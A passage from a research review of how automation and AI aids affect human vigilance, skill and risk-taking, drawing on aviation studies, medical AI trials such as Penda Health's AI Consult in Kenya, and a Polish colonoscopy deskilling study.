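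When the pilots let the flight computer manage the whole descent, 27% of their answers concerned the task at hand and 56% concerned other aspects of the flight. When they set each altitude and speed themselves, the figures were 50% and 29%. Automation therefore seems to have freed attention for planning, as its designers intended.

The share of pilots' thoughts that were unrelated to the flight was similar at both levels of automation, at 18% and 21%. It varied more with how the flight was going. The share was 21% when pilots were on course to meet the required altitudes and speeds, and 7% when they were not. It was 25% when neither pilot was operating the automation, and 2% when one of them was.

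Pilots mostly let their minds wander when they had little to do, which is often reasonable. But better automation creates more such periods, and Casner and Schooler warn that fixing its remaining faults might simply lead to more mind wandering. The comparison between levels of automation is weak because pilots chose which level to use, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one. Some pilots may also have been reluctant to admit that their minds had wandered.

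In a later study by the same researchers, pilots had to monitor a flight and report what they saw. According to UC Santa Barbara, they thought about unrelated things up to half the time and missed a quarter of the events they were monitoring for. Other tasks, such as talking to air traffic control, kept them alert but also made them miss things. Keeping pilots busy is therefore not enough unless the work also draws their attention to what they need to watch. Casner and Schooler cite an experiment in which even a perfunctory conversation about where the aircraft was and where it was going restored pilots' awareness of their position.

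### Flying closer to storms

Weather displays are a better test of risk compensation. A pilot who sees a gap between two storms can try to fly through it or land somewhere less convenient. Beringer and Ball (2004), in *The Effects of NEXRAD Graphical Data Resolution and Direct Weather Viewing*, studied whether sharper radar images make pilots more willing to fly through such gaps.

Thirty-two light-aircraft pilots flew a simulator towards Albuquerque, New Mexico, as heavy rain moved into the area. They did not have to reach the city. One group of eight had a map with no weather on it, while the others had radar images made up of blocks 2, 4 or 8 km wide. All the pilots could also see the weather through the window. American guidance is for pilots to stay at least 20 nautical miles (37 km) from a severe thunderstorm.

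| Radar image | Diverted to another airport | Came within 20 nautical miles of a storm | Came within 10 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 8 km blocks | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 4 km blocks | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 2 km blocks | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Pilots with sharper radar images tended to fly closer to the storms, but the differences in distance could be due to chance. Pilots with no radar image flew about as close as those with the sharpest image and were the least likely to divert, so the experiment isn't evidence that having a weather display is worse than having none.

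The coarse images may have kept pilots away by exaggerating the storms. If any 2 km square within a larger block was red, meaning heavy rain, the software coloured the whole block red. Pilots with 8 km blocks could have kept the same distance from the red areas on the screen as everyone else and still ended up farther from the actual storm. In that case, the sharper images removed an accidental safety margin without making anyone more willing to take risks.

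Sharp images can also give pilots too much confidence in old information. The images in the experiment were six minutes old when they appeared and stayed on the screen for another six. In 12 minutes, a storm moving at 30 knots travels 6 nautical miles, so a gap between storms on the screen may already have closed. Of the 24 pilots with radar, 8 seemed to use it to steer around individual storms, and all 8 had one of the two sharper versions. In the speed-choice model, an aid does the most harm when people overestimate it, which is easy to do with a detailed but outdated map.

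### Electronic displays and fatal accidents

In the early 2000s, manufacturers of light aircraft replaced most cockpit dials with computer screens, a design known as a glass cockpit. The screens can combine flight instruments with maps, weather and engine readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) expected them to improve safety, and compared accidents in single-engine aircraft built between 2002 and 2006 with and without them.

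NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) reports no significant improvement in safety from glass cockpits. Trescott gives the figures in *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*.

| | Electronic displays | Conventional dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
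| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Average trip length | 96 miles | 25 miles |

The total accident rates per hour were almost the same, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with electronic displays. The pilots in the electronic-display group also had more flying experience and higher qualifications than those in the conventional group.

The two groups of aircraft were used for different kinds of flying. Flying schools made more use of the conventional aircraft, which had more accidents during take-off and landing, when speeds are low and people usually survive. Owners used the electronic aircraft for longer trips and more instrument flying in poor visibility. But AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) reports that the electronic group also had a higher fatal accident rate when the NTSB looked only at personal and business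 flights. Differences in the amount of teaching therefore can't explain the whole gap, although the small number of fatal accidents makes all these rates uncertain.

The aircraft explain much of it. Electronic displays arrived at about the same time as fast new aircraft from Cirrus and Columbia. In *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, a study for an American pilots' association, Kenny separated these from established models made by companies such as Cessna and Piper. Kenny's counts give the following rates of fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years (one aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for a year) from 2001 to 2010.

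| | Electronic displays | Conventional dials |
|---|---|---|
| Established models | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| Cirrus and Columbia | 1.80 | 1.93 |
| All of these aircraft | 1.26 | 1.10 |

Aircraft with electronic displays had a lower fatal accident rate than aircraft with dials, both among established models and among the faster Cirrus and Columbia models. Their overall rate was higher because Cirrus and Columbia models made up about half of their time in service, compared with less than 4% for aircraft with dials. Comparing only the overall rates would wrongly make the displays look dangerous. The lower rates within each group are weak evidence of a benefit, because they depend on just 16 fatal accidents in established models with electronic displays and 6 in Cirrus and Columbia aircraft with dials.

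At the NTSB's public meeting, board member Robert Sumwalt asked, "Were the differences because of the aircraft or the mission?" According to Trescott, a staff member replied that he couldn't say for sure. A reader of Trescott's article pointed out that the aircraft can influence the mission. A pilot who would cancel a trip in bad weather if the plane had dials may decide to fly if it has a moving map and a weather display. If so, adjusting for the type of trip would remove from the results the risk compensation that researchers want to measure.

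Kenny's rates avoid this problem because they don't adjust for how people used each aircraft. Any extra fatal accidents on riskier trips would still raise the rate for aircraft with electronic displays. But the rates don't adjust for flight hours either, and the NTSB found that aircraft with electronic displays flew fewer hours a year. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same pilots before and after they changed displays, and record the trips they cancelled as well as the ones they flew.

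### Feedback from recorded flights

Airlines coach pilots through flight-data monitoring. An airliner records speed, altitude, engine settings and other measurements throughout each flight, and software later searches the recordings for events such as a hard landing or a steep descent close to the ground. Analysts look for patterns across many flights. If they need to know why something happened, a trusted intermediary, often another pilot, can contact the crew without revealing their names to management. International standards require these programmes for larger airliners, but American airlines run them voluntarily.

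These programmes are meant to be non-punitive, except in cases such as deliberate violations. The United States has a separate system that lets pilots report their own mistakes. *Lessons Lost Accident Analysis* describes it as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Pilots can therefore explain an error with less fear of losing their jobs.

Fleet managers who use cameras know who was driving, and a recorded event may affect the driver's pay, so drivers have a stronger reason than pilots both to change their behavior and to game the measure. Pilots can game flight-data monitoring too, but they have less to gain. An airline can also use the data to fix problems that no individual caused. If many crews descend too steeply at the same airport, the approach procedure may need to change.

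There is little evidence on how much flight-data monitoring improves safety. Steep descents may become rarer after an airline gives crews feedback, but something else, such as a new approach procedure, may be the cause. The fleet trials without a control group have the same problem. Serious accidents are far too rare for one airline to detect an effect on them.

In a simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more conscientious in general, so the result doesn't show that an airline could create the same attitude by coaching.

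### Terrain and collision warnings

Ground-proximity systems warn a crew that they are about to hit the ground, and collision-avoidance systems instruct them to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The aviation industry says that ground-proximity warnings have made it much rarer for crews to fly a working airliner into a hillside. This is plausible, but the evidence is largely comparisons over time, and radar, charts and training improved over the same period.

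In an older paper, *Identifying and Mitigating Risks*, Olson notes that the overall accident rate had barely improved in fifteen years despite both kinds of warning. But the overall rate is a poor test of a specialised device. If 10% of accidents involve flying into terrain and a warning prevents half of them, total accidents fall by only 5%. A modest rise in accidents from another cause could hide that benefit.

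Hedlund's four conditions may explain why pilots don't seem to compensate much for these warnings. Pilots know about the systems but seldom hear a serious alarm, so they have little chance to learn how close they can safely fly to a mountain. They also have little reason to try, since an airline pilot gains almost nothing from passing nearer to a mountain or another aircraft and would die with the passengers in a crash. Air traffic control and published routes set most of the distances anyway.

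Crews also practise a fixed response to these alarms. A driver can treat a following-distance alert as a sign of how much room is left, but a crew that hears "pull up" has to climb at once. The pilots in the weather experiment, by contrast, could choose their own route and had a destination to reach. An AI coach in a van is more like the weather display, since it gives information often and the driver may save time by driving closer to the safety limits.

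It makes sense for pilots to obey a warning immediately when waiting could be fatal and a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary climb, but less sense when the warning is of a fire and the crew has time to check it. Mosier cites a study in which pilots facing contradictory information took longer and checked more, but under time pressure they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed problems less accurately. Designers therefore need to make clear which warnings require immediate action and which ones pilots should check first.

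### AI assistants in the cockpit

Companies are testing AI assistants for pilots, but there is little public evidence on how the assistants affect attention or risk-taking. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes two European research projects, JARVIS from Collins and DARWIN from Honeywell, that are developing digital assistants. One of DARWIN's aims is to reduce workload, but a trial that measured only workload could miss a loss of vigilance.

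The closest AI equivalent of a coach would be software that reviews a flight and debriefs the crew. EASA slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, list assessing training performance as a possible use of AI. According to African Pilot (2026), pilots' organisations also see benefits from AI in flight-data monitoring, but they warn that relying uncritically on automated help could weaken pilots' awareness and decision-making. No well-known trial has compared AI debriefing with ordinary feedback and measured how pilots fly afterwards.

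European aviation regulators are still writing their rules for AI. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal, which covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, 2025).

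EASA sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 cooperates with one, and Level 3 covers advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) added guidance on Level 3 in a draft that was open for comment until August. Slides published by ICAO list the risk of deskilling among the ethical issues that developers should assess.

The US Federal Aviation Administration warned about dependence on automation well before the current AI systems. In 2013 it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions allowed, because continuous use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the agency advises against treating AI as if it were a person and stresses that people remain responsible for the systems they build and use.

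EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* proposes that a Level 2 system must bear no risk of "manipulating the end user's behaviour". This requirement could directly affect AI coaching, because a coach's purpose is to change behaviour. Telling a pilot that an approach was too steep is ordinary feedback, but using streaks, rankings or carefully timed praise to change how the pilot flies would be harder to distinguish from manipulation.

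## Do clinicians check less when AI advises them or reviews their work?

In experiments, clinicians who see AI advice before deciding do worse when the advice is wrong, and radiologists find far fewer of the cancers that their software has missed. Having AI review the work afterwards looks safer. In Kenyan clinics where AI checked clinicians' notes, the clinicians' first drafts improved over the following weeks, which suggests that they weren't leaving mistakes for the software to catch. Hardly anyone has measured whether clinicians take new risks because they have AI help.

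This evidence comes from studies of AI, though in one of them the researchers only pretended that their advice came from AI. Most of the systems advise on a decision, which isn't coaching in the strict sense. The Kenyan system comes much closer to coaching, because it comments on clinicians' own work during every visit, and their employer used the results to coach them.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

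In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

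Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% of the time in the other group.

The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors, so the loss on those three must have been larger. If the errors did no harm in the three sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones was 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the flawed cases.

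Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the result doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Some of the gap may have arisen because correct recommendations helped the other group. Measuring any harm from the flawed advice would require a third group working without AI.

The problem could be smaller with real patients than in written cases, because a physician can examine the patient again, order a test or notice that the treatment isn't working, and any of these might expose a wrong diagnosis. But it could also be larger in practice than in the trial. These physicians knew that researchers were studying them, had taken a course on AI's faults, and met errors in half of their cases, which should have made them suspicious. They would have had less reason to check any particular answer in a clinic where the advice was wrong once in fifty cases.

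*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The physicians then submitted up to three diagnoses, which included the right one 74.6% of the time with AI and 62.3% without it.

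When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not. About 70% of the agreement would therefore probably have happened without the AI's advice, because the cases that misled the AI also misled people. The 55.8% rate alone would overstate automation bias, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred physicians from using other references, so the AI's overall benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the system.

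Physicians can also benefit too little from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Researchers who measure only the harm from wrong advice will miss this loss.

### What radiologists look at

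In the best-known imaging experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product but involved no real AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience only partly protected them from wrong suggestions.

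In another experiment from 2023, AI with a systematic bias reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, showing them an explanation of the AI's prediction made no significant difference.

A more recent study from the University of Nottingham used a commercial AI product and tracked readers' eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy cases it marked as suspicious.

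| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, among those the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases cleared, among those the AI marked | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, in cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Readers moved their eyes from point to point 6% less often when the AI had missed the cancer. The researchers, quoted in Hall's (2026) *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But that drop seems too small to explain why detection nearly halved. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them, much as students in the circuit-board experiment looked at defects without registering them.

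Readers may also have become less willing to recall patients, which would increase missed cancers and reduce false alarms even if they searched just as carefully. They cleared more healthy cases with AI, even though the AI had wrongly marked them. The software gives each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured readers. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the same work, reports that each fixation was slightly shorter in these cases, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The study can't fully separate this reluctance from automation bias, partly because every reader used the AI second.

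The drop from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers the AI misses. If the AI misses 10% of all cancers, the 32-point drop means readers miss about three more cancers in every hundred. The AI still improves detection overall if its marks help readers find more than three extra cancers among the other ninety.

Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), did find that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately overall with AI. *Sharper Screening* reports that their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and that they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the lesions instead of 4.4. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is reasonable when the AI marks the right places, but searching this way would make it harder to find a cancer the AI didn't mark.

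Cancers are also far more common in these experiments than in ordinary screening. People miss targets more often when they are rare, so radiologists could miss more unmarked cancers in practice. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe raises this low-prevalence effect in Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

### AI that checks the notes

With AI Consult, the clinician decides first and the AI then looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it to check the work of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, often with no specialist to ask.

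At first, clinicians had to request a check by clicking a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that they did so in 21.7% of 258,106 visits during eight months of 2024, although use rose from 4% to 47% over that time. According to the paper, overconfidence limits a system like this, because clinicians who don't suspect a mistake have no reason to ask for help.

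Clinicians also often left their notes unchanged after receiving the AI's answer. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found this in 62% of the 1,469 records they reviewed from this period. Sometimes that was wise, since the AI had made an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8%.

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When a clinician finishes one part of the record and moves to the next, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of the relevant guidelines. It does this for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The result comes back in about three seconds as one of three colours:

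- Green is a tick that means the AI found no problem.
- Yellow is a bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision as it was.

A yellow alert can still lead to an important diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold, but an alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the alerts helpful about half the time and says the rest are rarely wrong.

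Penda added the green tick after noticing that clinicians had come to depend on the AI in a small way. An early design displayed nothing when the AI found no problem, and clinicians paused in case an alert was coming. The tick let them carry on, but it may also make them overconfident. Physicians who later rated the records found a diagnostic error in about one in five of those that ended with a green result for diagnosis, and a treatment error in about one in three of those that ended with one for treatment.

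### Fewer errors in the first study

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the software ran in the background without displaying anything, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

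In the main seven-week period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which limits how much these interests could have affected the scores. But they saw only the written record, so visits could have scored better if the tool led clinicians to write fuller notes about the same care. Two raters who judged the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

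The tool had much less effect in its first month. Clinicians who could see the alerts left nearly as many serious problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda then appointed colleagues to encourage use of the tool, offered weekly coaching, and showed each clinician how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with that of their peers. The reduction in treatment errors grew from about 4%, which could be due to chance, to 13%. Engineers had also made the software faster, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement, but the pattern resembles the NIOSH trial, in which warning lights had a much larger effect when a supervisor was involved.

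### Did clinicians wait for the alert?

If clinicians had begun to rely on AI Consult to find their mistakes, their first drafts should have got worse. Korom and colleagues measured the quality of first drafts by the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red. They also measured the share in which a red result remained at the end.

| | With AI Consult | Without it (alerts hidden) |
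|---|---|---|
| Red on a first check, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Red on a first check, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Red at the end of the visit, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Red at the end of the visit, end of study | 20% | 40% |

First drafts improved with the tool and stayed about the same without it. By the end of the study, the groups' rates of serious alerts differed by 10 to 15 percentage points at the first check and by about 20 points at the end of a visit. At least half of the reduction therefore seems to have come from better drafts, and the rest from clinicians correcting what the AI flagged.

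This split is only approximate, because clinicians have already seen any alerts about the history and diagnosis before the first check of the treatment, and improving those earlier notes could lead to a better treatment plan. But first checks also improved when the researchers looked only at the patient's history, which the clinician writes before the diagnosis or treatment.

This is some of the best evidence that AI coaching can make people more careful before it prompts them, but it is weakened because the same AI coached the clinicians and graded their drafts. A clinician who learns to enter the patient's vital signs before moving on will trigger fewer red alerts. This improves care if the clinician used to skip those measurements, but it changes only the paperwork if the clinician already took them and wrote them down later.

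GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the visits and found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physician raters found a 13% reduction. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit an AI, which could explain some of the gap. But the physicians also found a reduction, so this is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Although clinicians improved on average, the rate rose again towards the end of the study among those who left the most red alerts unresolved. The researchers suspect that these clinicians had stopped paying attention to the tool. They also did not switch the alerts off to see whether the better drafts would last.

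### Better decisions, but no clear change in outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested more directly whether patients benefit. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

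Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't. The two groups of clinicians saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The margin of error ranged from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit or rule out a small harm.

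Errors can fall without visibly improving outcomes because most errors do no obvious harm within two weeks. The 2025 figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits even with the tool, while only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. The researchers designed that trial to detect a halving of failures. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

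The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have used AI Consult until the week before. If they kept any habits they learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

Over-reliance does not seem to have been the main problem, and patients may have lost more from ignored advice than from bad advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought clinicians' responses to the advice were unjustified in 72% of these cases.

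### Do clinicians take new risks?

A clinician who feels safer with AI might treat a patient they would once have sent to hospital, order fewer tests, or send someone home sooner. None of these studies was designed to measure such risk compensation, but the 2026 trial recorded a few decisions that might reveal it.

Clinicians with AI Consult tested 5.1% of patients at risk of diabetes, compared with 5.8% without it. They ran malaria tests on 26 of the 30 patients they gave malaria drugs, compared with 23 of 29, and referred 34% of eligible children to a nutritionist, compared with 29%. All these differences could be due to chance, and they don't consistently point to more risk or more caution. In the 2025 study, the physicians who rated the visits found that clinicians with the tool missed fewer important tests.

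Visits were no shorter with AI either, so clinicians did not seem to use the added safety to hurry. The typical visit in the 2025 study lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and in the 2026 trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Responding to alerts takes time, though, so clinicians could have examined patients more quickly without shortening the visit.

Radiology offers a closer parallel to drivers who go faster when they have better brakes. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study of four commercial products in which some radiologists finished each case 6 to 17 seconds sooner. Their accuracy did not improve, and false positives increased. They may have used the AI's help to read faster instead of more accurately, or the AI may not have been able to improve their accuracy much. Asking some radiologists to keep their old pace would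 help distinguish these explanations.

Clinical officers meet several of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation. They notice the alerts, are free to override them, and have a reason to hurry when patients are waiting. Their mistakes mostly endanger the patient. But AI Consult warns about missing tests and unsafe treatment, so it discourages some of the risks clinicians might otherwise take. As with a following-distance alert, any compensation is more likely to appear in decisions the system doesn't check well. It relies on the clinician's notes, so it has no direct information about how ill a child looks or how briefly the clinician examined them.

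Researchers could test this directly at Penda by turning the tool on for randomly chosen clinicians. They could then use Penda's records to compare how often clinicians with and without the tool refer patients who arrive with the same symptoms and vital signs, how many tests they order, and how soon those patients come back. If clinicians with AI began keeping sicker patients at the clinic, they should refer fewer of those with the most worrying signs. The researchers would also have to follow patients who went elsewhere, since a patient who dies at another hospital could otherwise be counted as a successful discharge.

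### Advice before a judgement or review after it

A brief from AHRQ, an American government agency for healthcare research, describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output. Reviewing is demanding because a clinician who starts with a plausible diagnosis from the AI has to look for reasons it might be wrong and think of alternatives it leaves out, without being prompted to do either.

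When AI reviews work afterwards, the clinician does the whole task and the AI points out possible mistakes. The clinician has to draft carefully, take alerts seriously, and be confident enough to reject bad alerts. AHRQ also notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. This may help explain why Penda's clinicians learned from AI Consult, since each alert concerned a decision they had just made.

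An AI reviewer can reduce errors overall even if it makes clinicians less careful. Suppose clinicians make errors in 20% of their first drafts, the AI flags 70% of those errors, and clinicians correct 80% of what it flags. This removes 56% of the errors (0.7 × 0.8) and leaves errors in 8.8% of visits. If clinicians became careless because they expected the AI to catch their mistakes, their first-draft error rate would have to rise to about 45% before patients were worse off than without AI.

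That margin depends on clinicians acting on the alerts. If they correct only 40% of the errors the AI flags, a rise in draft errors from 20% to 28% cancels the benefit. If they learn from the alerts and their draft errors fall to 15%, the final error rate is 10.8%, even at the same 40% correction rate. The calculation assumes that the AI catches new errors as often as old ones and that its false alarms do no harm.

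False alarms can lead a clinician to abandon a correct judgement. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with advice from an AI. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to overturn an initially correct estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Making a judgement first therefore only partly protects against wrong advice.

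Review also has to come early enough to be useful. Penda considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it. Checking each part of the record as the clinician finished it made changing the plan easier, but raised the risk of frequent interruptions.

None of these studies gave the same AI to some clinicians before they made a judgement and to others afterwards. The case for having AI review clinicians' work therefore depends on comparing studies of mammograms and written cases with studies of real clinic visits, in which the AI also made different kinds of mistakes. Some researchers are instead trying to make advice-first systems safer, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with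 72 physicians.

As AI improves, clinics may be tempted to give up the safer order, in which clinicians write first and the AI reviews their work. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that AI could eventually draft the notes for a health worker to edit. That would save time, but Penda's clinicians would then be checking the AI's draft instead of writing their own.

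## What skill and caution remain when the aid is switched off?

Switching an aid off can show whether it taught people anything. If it did, they are better at the work than they were before it arrived, but if it only did part of the work for them, they are no better, or worse if they have got out of practice. The results so far are mixed. In one study, doctors who had started using AI found fewer growths when it was off, but later studies found no decline. Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand can still do it, but many have trouble navigating without the computer. Surgical students improved after practising with an AI tutor, though they also became slower.

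Suppose a driver makes 10 errors per 100 miles before coaching and 6 with the coach on. If the driver makes 7 after the coach is switched off, three quarters of the improvement has lasted. If the driver goes back to 10, the coach's prompts helped only while it was on, and if the driver makes 12, the driver has come to depend on it. In the fleet and insurance trials, drivers kept much of their improvement for weeks after feedback or payments ended, though cameras and apps were still recording them.

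The test also helps to separate over-reliance from its after-effects. A doctor who searches less because software is also searching has no reason to search less once the software is off. If the doctor still finds less than before they had the aid, the cause is either lost skill or a lasting habit of searching less. But trainees improve and patients change over time, so a good test also follows doctors who never had the aid.

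### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that installed AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. For a separate trial, the centres turned the software on or off according to the date, so doctors still did about half their examinations without it. The researchers compared roughly three months before installation with three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation.

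| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience.

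Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they started using it. If the doctors had lost skill, the software didn't make up for it. But detection rates with and without the AI would also have fallen if fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

The mix of patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the extra work may have left doctors rushed or tired. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and some of the extra ones must have replaced screening, so the doctors may not have been much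 busier. The waiting-list patients are a bigger problem, because they may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of all patients had come for an examination.

The fall also varied between centres and doctors. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 percentage points, perhaps partly because its initial rate was high by chance. The two centres that started near 22% dropped least. Five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two thirds of the overall decline. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, the same as their male colleagues' rate, which had dropped only slightly, possibly by chance.

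Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 6 per 100 examinations, so any loss was mostly in detecting less dangerous growths. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were making less effort.

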